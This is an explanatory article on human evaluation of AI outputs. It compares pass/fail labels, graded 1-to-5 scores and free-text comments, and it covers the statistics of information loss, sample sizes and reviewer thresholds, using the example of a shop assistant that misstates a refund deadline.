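# Pass/fail labels, 1-to-5 scores and written comments in human evaluation of AI outputs

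## Three ways to record a reviewer's judgment

In human evaluation, people judge what an AI system produces. Companies use it to find out whether a chatbot is good enough for customers, researchers use it to compare language models, and both use it to test the automatic measures that replace human reviewers when there is too much to read. The reviewer may be a subject expert, a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The output they judge may be a single response, a whole conversation, or the complete run of an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as looking up an order).

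A pass/fail label records whether an output meets a stated requirement. A graded score places the output on an ordered scale, usually 1 to 5. A written comment describes in free text what the output got wrong or right. A reviewer can give all three after a single reading, but they produce quite different data.

### One refund reply, three records

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant how long they have to return a pair of headphones. The assistant thanks the customer, explains where to find the return form, and says the deadline is 30 days, but the shop's policy is 14 days. The rest of the reply is correct and the tone is friendly.

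A reviewer records "fail" when asked whether the reply tells the customer the correct refund policy. The same reviewer gives the reply a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale because most of it is good. The reviewer types "says 30 days, policy is 14" in a comment box.

A pass/fail label records a decision, so anyone can count the fails and act on them without interpreting them first. But a reply that insulted the customer and invented a restocking fee would also get a fail, and it would look identical to the headphones reply in the data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar example. It says that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. The guide recommends partial credit, so that results reflect a "continuum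 of success".

The score places the reply on such a continuum, above the insulting reply and below a flawless one, but it doesn't show the reason for the rating. A curt, badly organised reply with the right deadline might also earn a 3, and the two need entirely different repairs. The shop also can't tell from the score whether to let this reply reach a customer, unless somebody has already decided what a 3 permits.

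The comment states both the error and the correction, so an engineer could start work from those six words. But they don't show how serious the reviewer thought the mistake was or whether the reviewer liked the tone, and you can't average them with the next reviewer's comment.

How much a label leaves out depends largely on how specific the requirement behind it is. "Is this a good reply?" is a very broad requirement. A check is a pass/fail question about one specific property, such as "does the reply state the correct refund period?" A fail on that check gives almost the same information as the comment, since it locates the fault but omits the figure of 30. Anthropic's guide sketches a test of a refund conversation that checks separately whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. However, someone must think of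 each question beforehand, whereas a reviewer with a blank comment box can report a problem that nobody had listed.

Three neighbouring terms come up wherever people discuss these formats:

- In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs and chooses the better one.
- A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging an output, such as whether it follows the refund policy.
- An automated judge is a language model that grades outputs in place of a human reviewer.

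A label or a score can be based on a rubric. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses "rubric scoring" for 1-to-5 ratings against explicit criteria. An automated judge can return a label, a score or a comment, just as a person can. Pairwise comparison is the real alternative to these three methods, because the reviewer decides only which of two outputs is better, not how good either one is. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which language researchers document their experiments, calls rating an output "direct quality estimation", choosing between outputs "relative quality estimation", and comments "qualitative feedback".

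### What the reviews are for

How the team plans to use the answers determines whether it matters that a format drops the reason or the severity. Reviews serve four purposes, and a format that suits one can be close to useless for another.

**Deciding on a release.** The team must decide whether a version of the assistant is good enough for customers, and scores of 3 don't settle that until someone sets the lowest acceptable score. The severity of failures also matters. A customer who trusts the 30-day figure and sends the headphones back on day 20 loses the refund, however pleasant the message was. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, suggest in their FAQ *AI Evals* that teams report failures that should block a release separately from failures they can tolerate.

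When a team rewrites an assistant's instructions, it may compare replies from the old and new versions to see whether they got better. A harsh reviewer distorts this comparison only a little if they judge both versions equally harshly. A coarse record, such as an overall pass/fail label, can distort it more. If the old version gave the wrong deadline rudely and the new one gives the wrong deadline politely, both are marked as fails and the label doesn't show the improvement in tone.

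The winner of a comparison may still be unfit to release, though it is easy to assume otherwise. The polite version of the refund reply, for example, wins its comparison but misinforms the customer. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, separate selecting the best model from characterising how good that model is. They argue that evaluation techniques concentrate on selection, whereas detecting crucial problems requires characterisation.

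A team may review a sample of replies each week to see whether the assistant is getting better or worse. If the share of passing replies drops from 92% to 88%, the assistant may have deteriorated, but customers may also have started asking harder questions, or a stricter reviewer may have joined. Tracking therefore requires reviewers to apply the same standard from month to month, which a one-off comparison does not. It also differs from pre-release testing, which Husain and Shankar describe as using small, purpose-built sets to guard against known failures. They describe monitoring as a way to discover failures in live traffic and estimate how often they happen.

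**Finding what to fix.** An engineer who receives "fail" or "3" has to reread the reply and work out what bothered the reviewer. The comment saves that step, but it doesn't explain what caused the error. The 30 days could come from an outdated help page or a different product's policy, or the model could have made the figure up, and the reviewer usually can't tell which. Husain and Shankar advise reviewers not to look for the cause while they review. In their experience, people who postpone that search write better notes and get through more material.

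Choosing a format is difficult mostly because the same reviews often have to serve two or three of these purposes at once.

### From quality to record

A simple model of the review process helps compare the formats more exactly. A reviewer perceives an output's quality imperfectly, then records that perception as a pass/fail label, a 1-to-5 score or a written comment.

In symbols, let $q$ be the quality of the output and $e$ the error in one reviewer's perception of it on one occasion. The reviewer perceives

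$$x = q + e.$$

The idea is much older than language models. Psychologists and survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus an error, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the approach over to people who label data for machine learning. They divide the error into three parts, which the headphones can illustrate:

- Some error comes from the item. If the policy page is unclear about whether the 14 days run from purchase or from delivery, every reviewer may stumble in the same place.
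- Some comes from stable habits of the reviewer. One person forgives a wrong number in a warm message and another never does.
- Some comes from passing circumstances, such as a tired reviewer who skims past the deadline in the fortieth reply of the afternoon.

Reviewer noise is variation in verdicts on the same output caused by the reviewer's habits or passing circumstances. Averaging over several people reduces both kinds of noise, while asking one person five times reduces only the passing kind, because that person's habits affect every verdict. Adding reviewers won't help if the policy page misleads them all in the same way.

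A threshold is the level of quality at which a reviewer's verdict changes from fail to pass. The reviewer records a pass if $x$ lies above it and a fail otherwise. A 1-to-5 scale works the same way with four thresholds, each separating one score from the next. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, describe the standard version, in which thresholds divide an unobserved continuous quantity into ordered categories. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) models annotators in the same two steps, with each annotator perceiving the true value with some noise and then applying thresholds to that perception. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses a closely related model for ratings of AI behaviour.

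If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that an output of quality $q$ receives score $k$ is

$$P(k) = \Phi(\tau_k - q) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - q),$$

where $\tau_{k-1}$ and $\tau_k$ are the thresholds below and above that score, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve lying below $z$. The lowest score has no threshold beneath it and the highest has none above.

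In an invented example, the refund reply has a quality of 0. A strict reviewer has thresholds at −1.3, −0.3, 0.7 and 1.7, and passes anything that would earn a 4 or a 5, so the pass threshold is 0.7. The chance that this reviewer gives the reply a 3 is $\Phi(0.7) - \Phi(-0.3) = 0.758 - 0.382$, or about 38%. A lenient reviewer perceives the reply with the same amount of error but has every threshold one unit lower.

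| Reviewer | Pass | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24% | 10% | 29% | 38% | 20% | 4% |
| Lenient | 62% | 1% | 9% | 29% | 38% | 24% |

(Rounding makes the scores in each row add up to 101%.)

The reply is the same in both rows, but the strict reviewer would most often fail it and give it a 3, while the lenient one would most often pass it and give it a 4. The strict reviewer's own verdicts would also vary, with the reply passing about one time in four. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a method for combining the ratings of several automated judges, builds on the point that each judge has its own thresholds, so the same rating from two judges can indicate different levels of quality.

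The records also don't show whether a reviewer sees more merit in everything or demands less. Raising every $x$ by one unit gives the same labels and scores as lowering every threshold by one unit. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, and either reviewer can be called "lenient".

Resolution is how small a difference in quality a format can detect with a given number of reviews. If the shop improved its assistant slightly, a format with fine resolution would reveal the change with fifty reviews of each version, while a coarser format would need many more reviews or a bigger improvement. Reducing noise or adding reviews makes smaller differences detectable. The position of the judge's thresholds also matters. In Ahn's model, a rating separates outputs well when their quality is near the thresholds, and poorly where the judge gives almost everything the same rating.

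One of the model's simplifications is that it treats quality as a single quantity. The refund reply has a good tone but gets the facts wrong, so a reviewer who gives it one overall score has to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy. A check on the deadline alone avoids most of that trade-off. For a reviewer with the policy open on the screen, a reply that gives 30 days is so far below the threshold that noise hardly affects the verdict.

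Another assumption of the model is that each output has one true quality, which reviewers can misjudge. That is reasonable for a refund deadline, but less so for whether a cheerful tone suits a customer who is complaining, where two careful people may want different things. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their framework, in which the true label can differ from person to person. Such disagreement isn't a mistake, and averaging it away would discard information the team might want.

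Written comments also involve a threshold of a kind, because a reviewer has to notice a flaw and think it worth typing, but nobody sees that threshold. If the note on the headphones doesn't mention the tone, the reviewer may have found the tone fine or may never have thought about it. Reviewers also describe the same flaw differently. One writes "says 30 days, policy is 14" and another writes "made-up return window", and a computer comparing the two strings would find almost nothing in common. Before anyone can count such comments, someone has to sort them into a failure list, a set of named failure types in which both would fall under "wrong refund deadline".

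## How much a pass/fail label or a graded score reveals about quality

Pass/fail labels and 1-to-5 scores both record less than the reviewer perceived. Whether average quality went up is one of the most common questions teams use reviews to answer, and the threshold model lets them calculate how much information is lost for that question.

### What a single threshold loses

Suppose the perceived quality $x$ of a shop's refund replies follows a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The spread comes partly from real differences between replies and partly from reviewer noise. The reviewer passes every reply above a threshold $\tau$. Let $z = (\tau - \mu)/\sigma$ be the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and let $p$ be the pass rate.

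The engineers then improve the assistant slightly, which raises the mean by a small amount $\delta$. If reviewers could write down $x$ itself, the average of their reviews would also be expected to rise by $\delta$, and each review would have a variance of $\sigma^2$. Statisticians measure the information in each review as the squared shift divided by the variance, $\delta^2/\sigma^2$. If each review carried half as much information, the engineers would need twice as many reviews to reach the same certainty.

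Labels register the improvement only through the replies that sat just below the threshold and now clear it. How many there are depends on the height of the bell curve at the threshold, $\varphi(z)$, so the pass rate rises by about $\varphi(z)\,\delta/\sigma$. Each label is a 1 or a 0, with variance $p(1-p)$. Squaring the rise, dividing by that variance and comparing the result with $\delta^2/\sigma^2$ gives the share of the information that a label keeps:

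$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

When half the outputs pass, the threshold is at the mean, where the curve's height is 0.399, so the share is $0.399^2/0.25$, or about 64%.

| Pass rate | Information kept | Outputs needed, compared with recording $x$ itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 22% | 4.5 times |
| 99% | 7% | 14 times |

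The share falls because fewer replies lie near the threshold. When 99% of replies already pass, a small general improvement turns very few failures into passes. Low pass rates have the same effect, so labels for an assistant that passes 20% of the time also keep 49%.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that splitting one of two correlated variables into two categories at its mean reduces the correlation to 79.8% of its original size and the explained variance to 63.7%. In one of Cohen's examples, a researcher who needs 84 cases with the full scale needs 133 after the split. Splitting one standard deviation from the mean, equivalent to a pass rate of 84%, more than doubles the number of cases needed.

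Cohen also argues that a measure's crudeness doesn't justify recording it less finely, because cutting it in two adds to the error it already contains. This applies to a reviewer's 1-to-5 score. Cohen allows that the constants may be up to 15% higher in practice, because real data never follow a normal curve exactly.

*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) is a survey of how accurate people want AI tools to be. If the analyst counts only the top answer, "Extremely", a respondent's move from "Somewhat" to "Very" doesn't change the count.

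In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik van Zwet (2026) describes his study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 clinical trials, two thirds of which had a two-valued outcome. The trials with two-valued outcomes enrolled more patients on average than the others, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The two groups may also differ in what they study, so this isn't a clean comparison of formats. The results do fit the study's conclusion that researchers enlarge their samples to make up for the information a two-valued outcome loses, but not by enough.

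### What more grades recover

With several thresholds, each category contributes its own piece of information. If $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ are the thresholds in standard deviations from the mean and $P_k$ is the share of outputs in category $k$, the total share kept is

$$\sum_k \frac{[\varphi(z_{k-1}) - \varphi(z_k)]^2}{P_k},$$

where $\varphi$ is zero at the two open ends. With two categories this reduces to the formula for a label.

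Cox (1957) asked where to put the cuts so that a small number of groups retains as much information as possible. Three years later an engineer working on signal transmission solved the equivalent problem numerically. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, tabulated the squared error that remains after reducing a normal signal of variance 1 to a few levels. Subtracting that error from one gives the share of information kept:

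| Categories | Squared error | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.190 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.080 | 92% |

Most of the extra information about quality that a graded score gives over a pass/fail label comes from adding a third category. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a note for medical researchers, also recommends several categories over two.

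With five categories, the error is smallest when they hold about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of the outputs. No team could train reviewers to hit those proportions, but evenly spaced levels are almost as accurate. Max calculated that using the best five evenly spaced levels raises the error only from 0.080 to 0.082.

A five-point scale reveals less about average quality when reviewers use little of its range. Suppose they give 70% of replies a 5, 25% a 4, 4% a 3 and 1% a 2. The formula then gives 63%, so the scale reveals no more about average quality than a pass/fail label with a 50% pass rate would. It still reveals much more than a label that passes every 4 and 5 on the same replies. That label has a 95% pass rate, for which the formula gives 22%.

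Reviewers may also be unable to tell neighbouring categories apart, so a scale may have fewer usable categories than it lists. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted a language model's answers into five levels. One of them used only four, and the pair couldn't reliably separate neighbouring levels, so the study's figures use a two-way distinction. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that pilot participants found a 1-to-5 scale more confusing for style than for content, and the researchers cut the style scale to three levels. Going from five well-placed categories to three raises the required sample by only about 14%, which a modest drop in reviewer noise would offset.

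### A rise from 80% to 85%

The shop's assistant passes review 80% of the time, and the team hopes a new version will pass 85% of the time. To work out how many outputs of each version to review, they follow the usual convention of accepting a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none and wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. These choices enter the calculation as the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

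With pass/fail labels, the number needed per version is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900.$$

For graded scores, the team first has to translate the improvement into a shift in quality. On a normal curve, an 80% pass rate puts the threshold 0.842 standard deviations below the mean, and an 85% pass rate puts it 1.036 below. The mean has therefore moved by 0.195 standard deviations. Five well-placed grades keep 92% of the information about that move, so

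$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{0.92 \times 0.195^2} \approx 450.$$

Using 1-to-5 scores halves the reviewing work, provided that reviewers' scores are no noisier than their pass/fail labels. The team can keep its pass line as one of the scale's four thresholds with almost no loss, since the scale still retains about 91% of the information about quality if the other three are sensibly placed.

Detecting smaller improvements takes many more ratings in either format, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82.5% takes about 3,800 labels per version. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applies the same arithmetic to pairwise comparisons, which also have two possible outcomes. If people prefer the new model 56% of the time, a 90% chance of detecting the preference requires about 730 choices. Lee concludes that inconclusive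 human evaluations frequently reflect too few judgments rather than equally good models. The opposite mistake, treating a difference as real when it could be due to chance, is also common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

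The figures of 900 and 450 both assume independent outputs. If the team takes nine replies from each of 100 conversations, faults will recur within a conversation, and the 900 labels will provide less information than 900 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an extreme case, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error was three times larger when Miller treated questions about the same passage as a group.

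### Do 1-to-5 scores need larger samples?

Contrary to what this arithmetic suggests, Husain and Shankar write that with 1-to-5 ratings "detecting statistical differences requires larger sample sizes" (*Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings*, an FAQ entry on hamel.dev, 2025). They give no calculation, but they do say that annotators draw the line between a 3 and a 4 inconsistently and often default to the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions. Both habits would waste information, and whether 1-to-5 ratings need larger samples depends on how much is lost.

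A 50% pass rate favours labels most. Even there, five well-used grades keep 92% of the information and a label keeps 64%, an advantage of about 1.45 to 1 for grades. If a reviewer's line between 3 and 4 shifts from one reply to the next, the effect is the same as extra error in $x$. For a label to reveal at least as much as a grade, grading has to add enough of that error to make the total variance of $x$ at least 45% larger than the variance behind the pass/fail verdicts.

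The reliability of a single reviewer's scores is the share of their variance that comes from the outputs and not from the reviewer. If pass/fail verdicts contain no reviewer noise, which is the assumption most favorable to labels, a label keeps 0.64 of the information about true quality, and a score keeps 0.92 times its reliability. The two are equal at a reliability of about 0.69, so labels need the smaller sample only if the scores' reliability is lower than that. At higher pass rates, scores can be less reliable and still need the smaller sample, because the break-even reliability falls to about 0.53 at an 80% pass rate and 0.37 at 90%.

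Some ratings have reliabilities below 0.69. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing for language models, uses an existing collection of ratings to plan how many reviewers it needs. In that collection, 50 people rated 11,075 drawings, and two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. An evaluation using one such score per drawing would need about 1.8 times as many drawings as one using a noiseless label with a 50% pass rate.

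But pass/fail verdicts on whether a drawing is creative are noisy too. People who can't agree whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 will also disagree about whether it passes. If the same noise enters both formats, scores keep their full advantage of 1.45, however large the noise is. The claim is therefore wrong as a general statement, though it can be true where grading makes reviewers much less consistent. Finding out how often that happens requires measuring agreement between reviewers.

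Part of the claim's appeal probably comes from comparing a pass/fail check on the refund period with a 1-to-5 rating of helpfulness. Reviewers answer the check more consistently mostly because they can look up the refund period. "Is this reply helpful?" is also a yes-or-no question, but reviewers can't look up the answer.

### When the failure rate is the question

All of these losses are of information about average quality. A team deciding on a release may instead want to know how often the assistant misstates the refund deadline, which a pass/fail check measures directly.

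Miller gives the standard error of a pass rate as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If 180 of 200 replies pass, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. If all 300 replies in a sample state the deadline correctly, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, since an assistant with a 1% failure rate would produce 300 correct replies only about 5% of the time. To get the same figure from an average score, the team would have to assume the shape of the curve's lower tail, where the normal model is least reliable. The 7% in the table for a 99% pass rate is therefore a reason not to use pass/fail counts to track small changes in general quality, but labels are still suitable for counting failures.

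Doctors often defend two-valued outcomes because their decisions are two-valued, since a patient either gets the drug or doesn't. A commenter on Erik van Zwet's post replied that a track coach doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that reads "fast" and "slow", even though each runner either makes the Olympic team or misses it. This argument suits a team choosing the better of two versions, which should measure quality on a fine scale and decide afterwards. It has less force for the refund deadline, where if one reply says 30 days and another says 14, at most one is correct. Van Zwet accepts that a two-valued outcome sometimes makes sense.

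Severe failures can also become more common while the average score stays the same. Suppose 1% of the old version's replies fall below a level the shop considers harmful, and the new version's scores have the same mean but a standard deviation 20% larger. If the scores follow a normal curve, the harmful share rises to 2.6%. One of van Zwet's readers raised a similar case as a fault of two-valued outcomes, because the pass rate changes although the average doesn't. Van Zwet answered that whether to call such a difference spurious is partly a matter of opinion. A shop worried about harm would want to detect this difference, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2.6% takes about 1,050 labels per version under the same convention as before.

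A team that collects scores can guard against this by counting the 1s as well as taking the mean, but this works only if raters give severe failures a 1. The headphones reply received a 3, so a count of the lowest scores would miss it, while a check on the deadline would catch it.

Scores also let the team choose a passing cutoff later, which is convenient but a little risky. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* warns against picking the cutoff that gives the most convincing result, because doing so exaggerates the difference and often produces a statistically significant result by chance. The team should therefore decide on the lowest passing score, such as 4, before anyone compares the versions.

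### Averaging labels and reusing prompts

Many coarse labels together can reveal a difference in quality too small for any reviewer to notice in a single reply. The strict reviewer in the refund example passes about 24% of replies of quality 0. If the quality of those replies rises by 0.1, a tenth of the reviewer's typical error, the pass rate rises to 27%. About 2,900 labels on each version would usually be enough to detect that difference.

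Pass/fail labels can reveal an improvement that leaves replies below the passing threshold because reviewers' judgments are noisy. A reviewer who made no errors would fail every one of those replies before and after the improvement, so no number of labels would show the change. Real variation in quality between replies also makes an improvement detectable, since some replies will always be close enough to the threshold to cross it. But if a more lenient reviewer judges the new version, more labels only measure the leniency more precisely.

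Extra labels improve the estimate of a plain average more when they go to new outputs, if any are available, than when they go to second opinions on old ones. A label on a new output helps to average out both the differences between outputs and the reviewer's noise, while a second label on the same output reduces only the noise. Miller works through a related case, in which a model answers each question more than once and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Getting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, while doubling the number of questions would cut it by half.

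Evidence from human reviewers mostly concerns rankings, and it is divided on how many ratings each item needs. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. With a fixed budget, one rating on each of many translations gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on seven other datasets, as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters is even higher when the simulation accounts for each rater's habits across items, rising from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

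Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies used different metrics and their raters disagreed for different reasons. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average scores from trained professionals, and they caution that the mix of noise may differ in other settings. The jump from 40 to 100 raters concerned mean absolute error, on a dataset where people's judgments differ widely. A shop comparing pass rates on refund replies is closer to the translation study and should normally spend its budget on more replies.

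Giving both versions the same prompts saves more than any of this. Some customers' questions are hard for every version and some are easy, and when each version gets its own set, luck in the draw adds noise to the comparison. With shared prompts, only the ones on which the two verdicts differ affect the result. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that pass only under the new version and $c$ the share that pass only under the old one. The improvement is $b - c$, and the variance of the paired difference is $b + c - (b-c)^2$. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the number of prompts depends on how often the verdicts part:

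| Pass only under the new version | Pass only under the old version | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | about 900 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 7% | 2% | about 275 |

In the top row, the versions succeed and fail independently, so pairing has no benefit. In the middle row, the team reviews 920 replies, two for each prompt, instead of the 1,800 it would need with separate sets of prompts.

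The middle row is also roughly what language models produce in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score alone, which is about half the variance without pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Tests like HumanEval mark answers automatically, so repeated answers take little effort to mark and the marking adds no reviewer noise. Human reviewers add noise that the two versions don't share, so pairing should help somewhat less when people do the marking.

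Pairing also helps graded scores, often more than it helps labels. If two versions' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula there gives one half.) Labels keep less of that correlation. Cohen calculated that cutting both variables at their means leaves about 0.64 of it, so a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying qualities becomes about 0.32 between the labels, and pairing reduces the variance by only about a third. Using the same prompts for both versions therefore reduces the work in both formats but doesn't close the gap between them.

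The saving also depends on who judges the outputs. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend having the same reviewer judge every system's output for a given input, because reviewers differ in harshness and some are strict only about particular subjects.

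## Pass/fail labels: one overall verdict or many specific checks

The calculations so far took the reviewer's threshold as given. In an actual review, somebody has to set that threshold, and the pass rate can depend on their choice as much as on the assistant.

### How a reviewer arrives at a label

A pass/fail label starts from a requirement, such as "the reply tells the customer how to return the item". Someone then decides how well a reply must meet the requirement to pass, and the reviewer marks every reply as a pass or a fail, including borderline ones.

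Two reviewers can read the headphones reply correctly and still disagree on whether it passes, because they apply different thresholds. The reply is sound except for its wrong deadline. It passes under a lenient threshold, which requires only that the customer could start the return after reading it, but fails under a strict one, which requires that an employee could send it without changing a word.

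Differences in strictness can have a large effect on the pass rate. The strict and lenient reviewers in the earlier example had pass thresholds of 0.7 and −0.3. If the quality of the shop's replies averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and each reviewer's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the strict reviewer passes 71% of the replies and the lenient one passes 90%. A manager learns little from a 90% pass rate without knowing which reviewer it came from.

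In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies let one domain expert set the threshold, for example a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. Nobody then has to reconcile conflicting verdicts, but the expert's habits affect every label.

A written rule lets several reviewers apply the same threshold, but it can only settle the cases its writer thought of. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, compares two rounds of labelling on 50 items. For a two-valued label on factual accuracy, Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The rounds typically differed on borderline items, where an omission counted as a factual gap in one round but not in the other. The shop would face the same problem with a reply that never mentions a deadline, so its rule should state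 whether leaving out the deadline counts as a fail.

Husain and Shankar suggest a routine for finding such gaps. Reviewers label the same outputs separately, work out which part of the rule caused each disagreement, add a definition or example to settle it, and relabel the affected outputs. If they still disagree, the domain expert decides and records the reason. Anthropic applies a similar standard to test cases. Two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on a case, and if they wouldn't, the case needs rewriting.

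### Why some practitioners prefer two options

Husain and Shankar think teams shouldn't use a 1-to-5 scale to postpone deciding what passes, even though doing so would avoid many of these difficulties. A reviewer can give the headphones reply a 3 without deciding whether a customer should receive it, but a pass/fail label forces that decision. In their experience, reviewers also work faster with pass/fail labels because nobody debates whether a reply is a 3 or a 4.

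In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan (2025), who writes about building AI products, also recommends pass/fail labels for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. Yan has found 1-to-5 scores hard to calibrate, because different people give different scores even with a detailed rubric. Stakeholders sometimes ask for such scores anyway, so that they can move the passing line later, say from 3 to 4. In Yan's experience, "exactly zero" of them ever move it, and they end up asking for a recommended threshold and reporting a pass rate.

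This case rests on experience with product teams, not on experiments. Yan's point about stakeholders is convincing for reporting, since an option that nobody uses isn't useful. But it doesn't apply to a team that compares two versions by their average scores, because that team doesn't need a passing line.

A forced choice between pass and fail is also less decisive than it sounds, because reviewers can still be unsure about a borderline reply. A reviewer who would have given it a 3 may now pass it on one reading and fail it on another. The strict reviewer in the earlier example would pass the headphones reply on about one reading in four. The forced choice does help expose vague requirements early, because a reviewer who has to choose soon notices that nobody has said whether a wrong deadline is enough to fail a reply.

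A bigger problem is that pass/fail labels don't record how badly a reply failed. If the old version's replies failed badly and the new version's fail only narrowly, the pass rate stays the same despite the improvement.

Labels are also less useful when pass rates are high, as the earlier calculations showed. Anthropic notes that a test with a 100% pass rate can still reveal that something has broken but gives no signal for improvement. Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing all its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and suggest a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful.

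A team can't choose what its customers ask, so for live traffic it can raise the pass threshold instead of picking harder test cases. In the example above, the lenient reviewer's labels keep about 35% of the information about average quality, and the strict reviewer's keep about 57%. However, with the stricter threshold, many of the replies that fail are ones the shop could accept.

### An "unsure" option

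Whether a third button marked "unsure" helps with borderline outputs depends on why the reviewer would press it. Sometimes the reviewer lacks a fact, perhaps because the policy page won't load. Anthropic recommends letting automated judges answer "Unknown" when they lack information, so that they don't invent a verdict, and the same option makes sense for people.

In other cases the reviewer has all the facts and finds both verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse how a forced choice affects such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A reviewer may think that only "yes" is reasonable, that only "no" is, or that both are, but a yes/no question allows only two answers. They call such a question underspecified.

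Suppose 100 people judge whether a cheerful tone suits a customer who is complaining. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 could accept either. If three quarters of the undecided people click "yes", the share of yes answers is

$$0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.70.$$

Another reply gets the same figure because 70 people firmly say yes and 30 firmly say no. The labels don't distinguish the first reply, whose tone is ambiguous, from the second, which readers disagree about. If the undecided people had leaned towards "no", the first reply would have scored 50%. Guerdan and colleagues resolve this by adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

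They also tested how ignoring the ambiguity affects the choice of an automated judge, using five commercial language models to judge toxicity. When they chose the judge in the usual way, by its agreement with forced-choice human labels, it performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for ambiguity. This doesn't directly show that people give better labels when they have a third option.

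If "unsure" means "close to the line", it is a middle grade, and the information formula applies to it. With the pass line at the average and a fifth of the outputs in the middle category, the share of information kept rises from 64% to about 75%. That is a useful gain from one extra button, provided that reviewers use it only for close calls.

Husain and Shankar's objection to middle scores also applies to an "unsure" option, since a tired reviewer can press it to avoid thinking. They think that if reviewers struggle to decide, the team hasn't defined success precisely enough. But Yan, who favours forced pass/fail verdicts, wants to let annotators declare a tie when they compare two outputs, because forcing them to pick a winner between near-identical outputs adds noise. The same reasoning seems to support an "unsure" option for borderline replies.

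A team that offers an "unsure" option has to decide in advance how to count it. With 80 passes, 12 fails and 8 unsure verdicts, the pass rate is 80% if unsure verdicts count as fails, 87% if the team drops them, and 88% if they count as passes. For a release decision, it is safest to count them as fails until the domain expert has looked at them.

### Replacing one verdict with several checks

Husain and Shankar suggest asking more questions to recover the gradation that a single pass/fail label loses. A reviewer checks for each expected fact separately instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and the team reports "4 out of 5 expected facts included".

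For the shop, the five facts might be the 14-day deadline, the location of the return form, the condition the item must be in, who pays the postage, and when the refund arrives. If the headphones reply gets only the deadline wrong, it passes four of the five checks. The number of passes gives the reply a score from 0 to 5, and the individual checks show which fact is wrong.

Each check still has its own threshold. A reply that says "about two weeks" might pass or fail the deadline check, depending on how literally the reviewer takes it. But this threshold is much easier to put into words than the one for "good reply".

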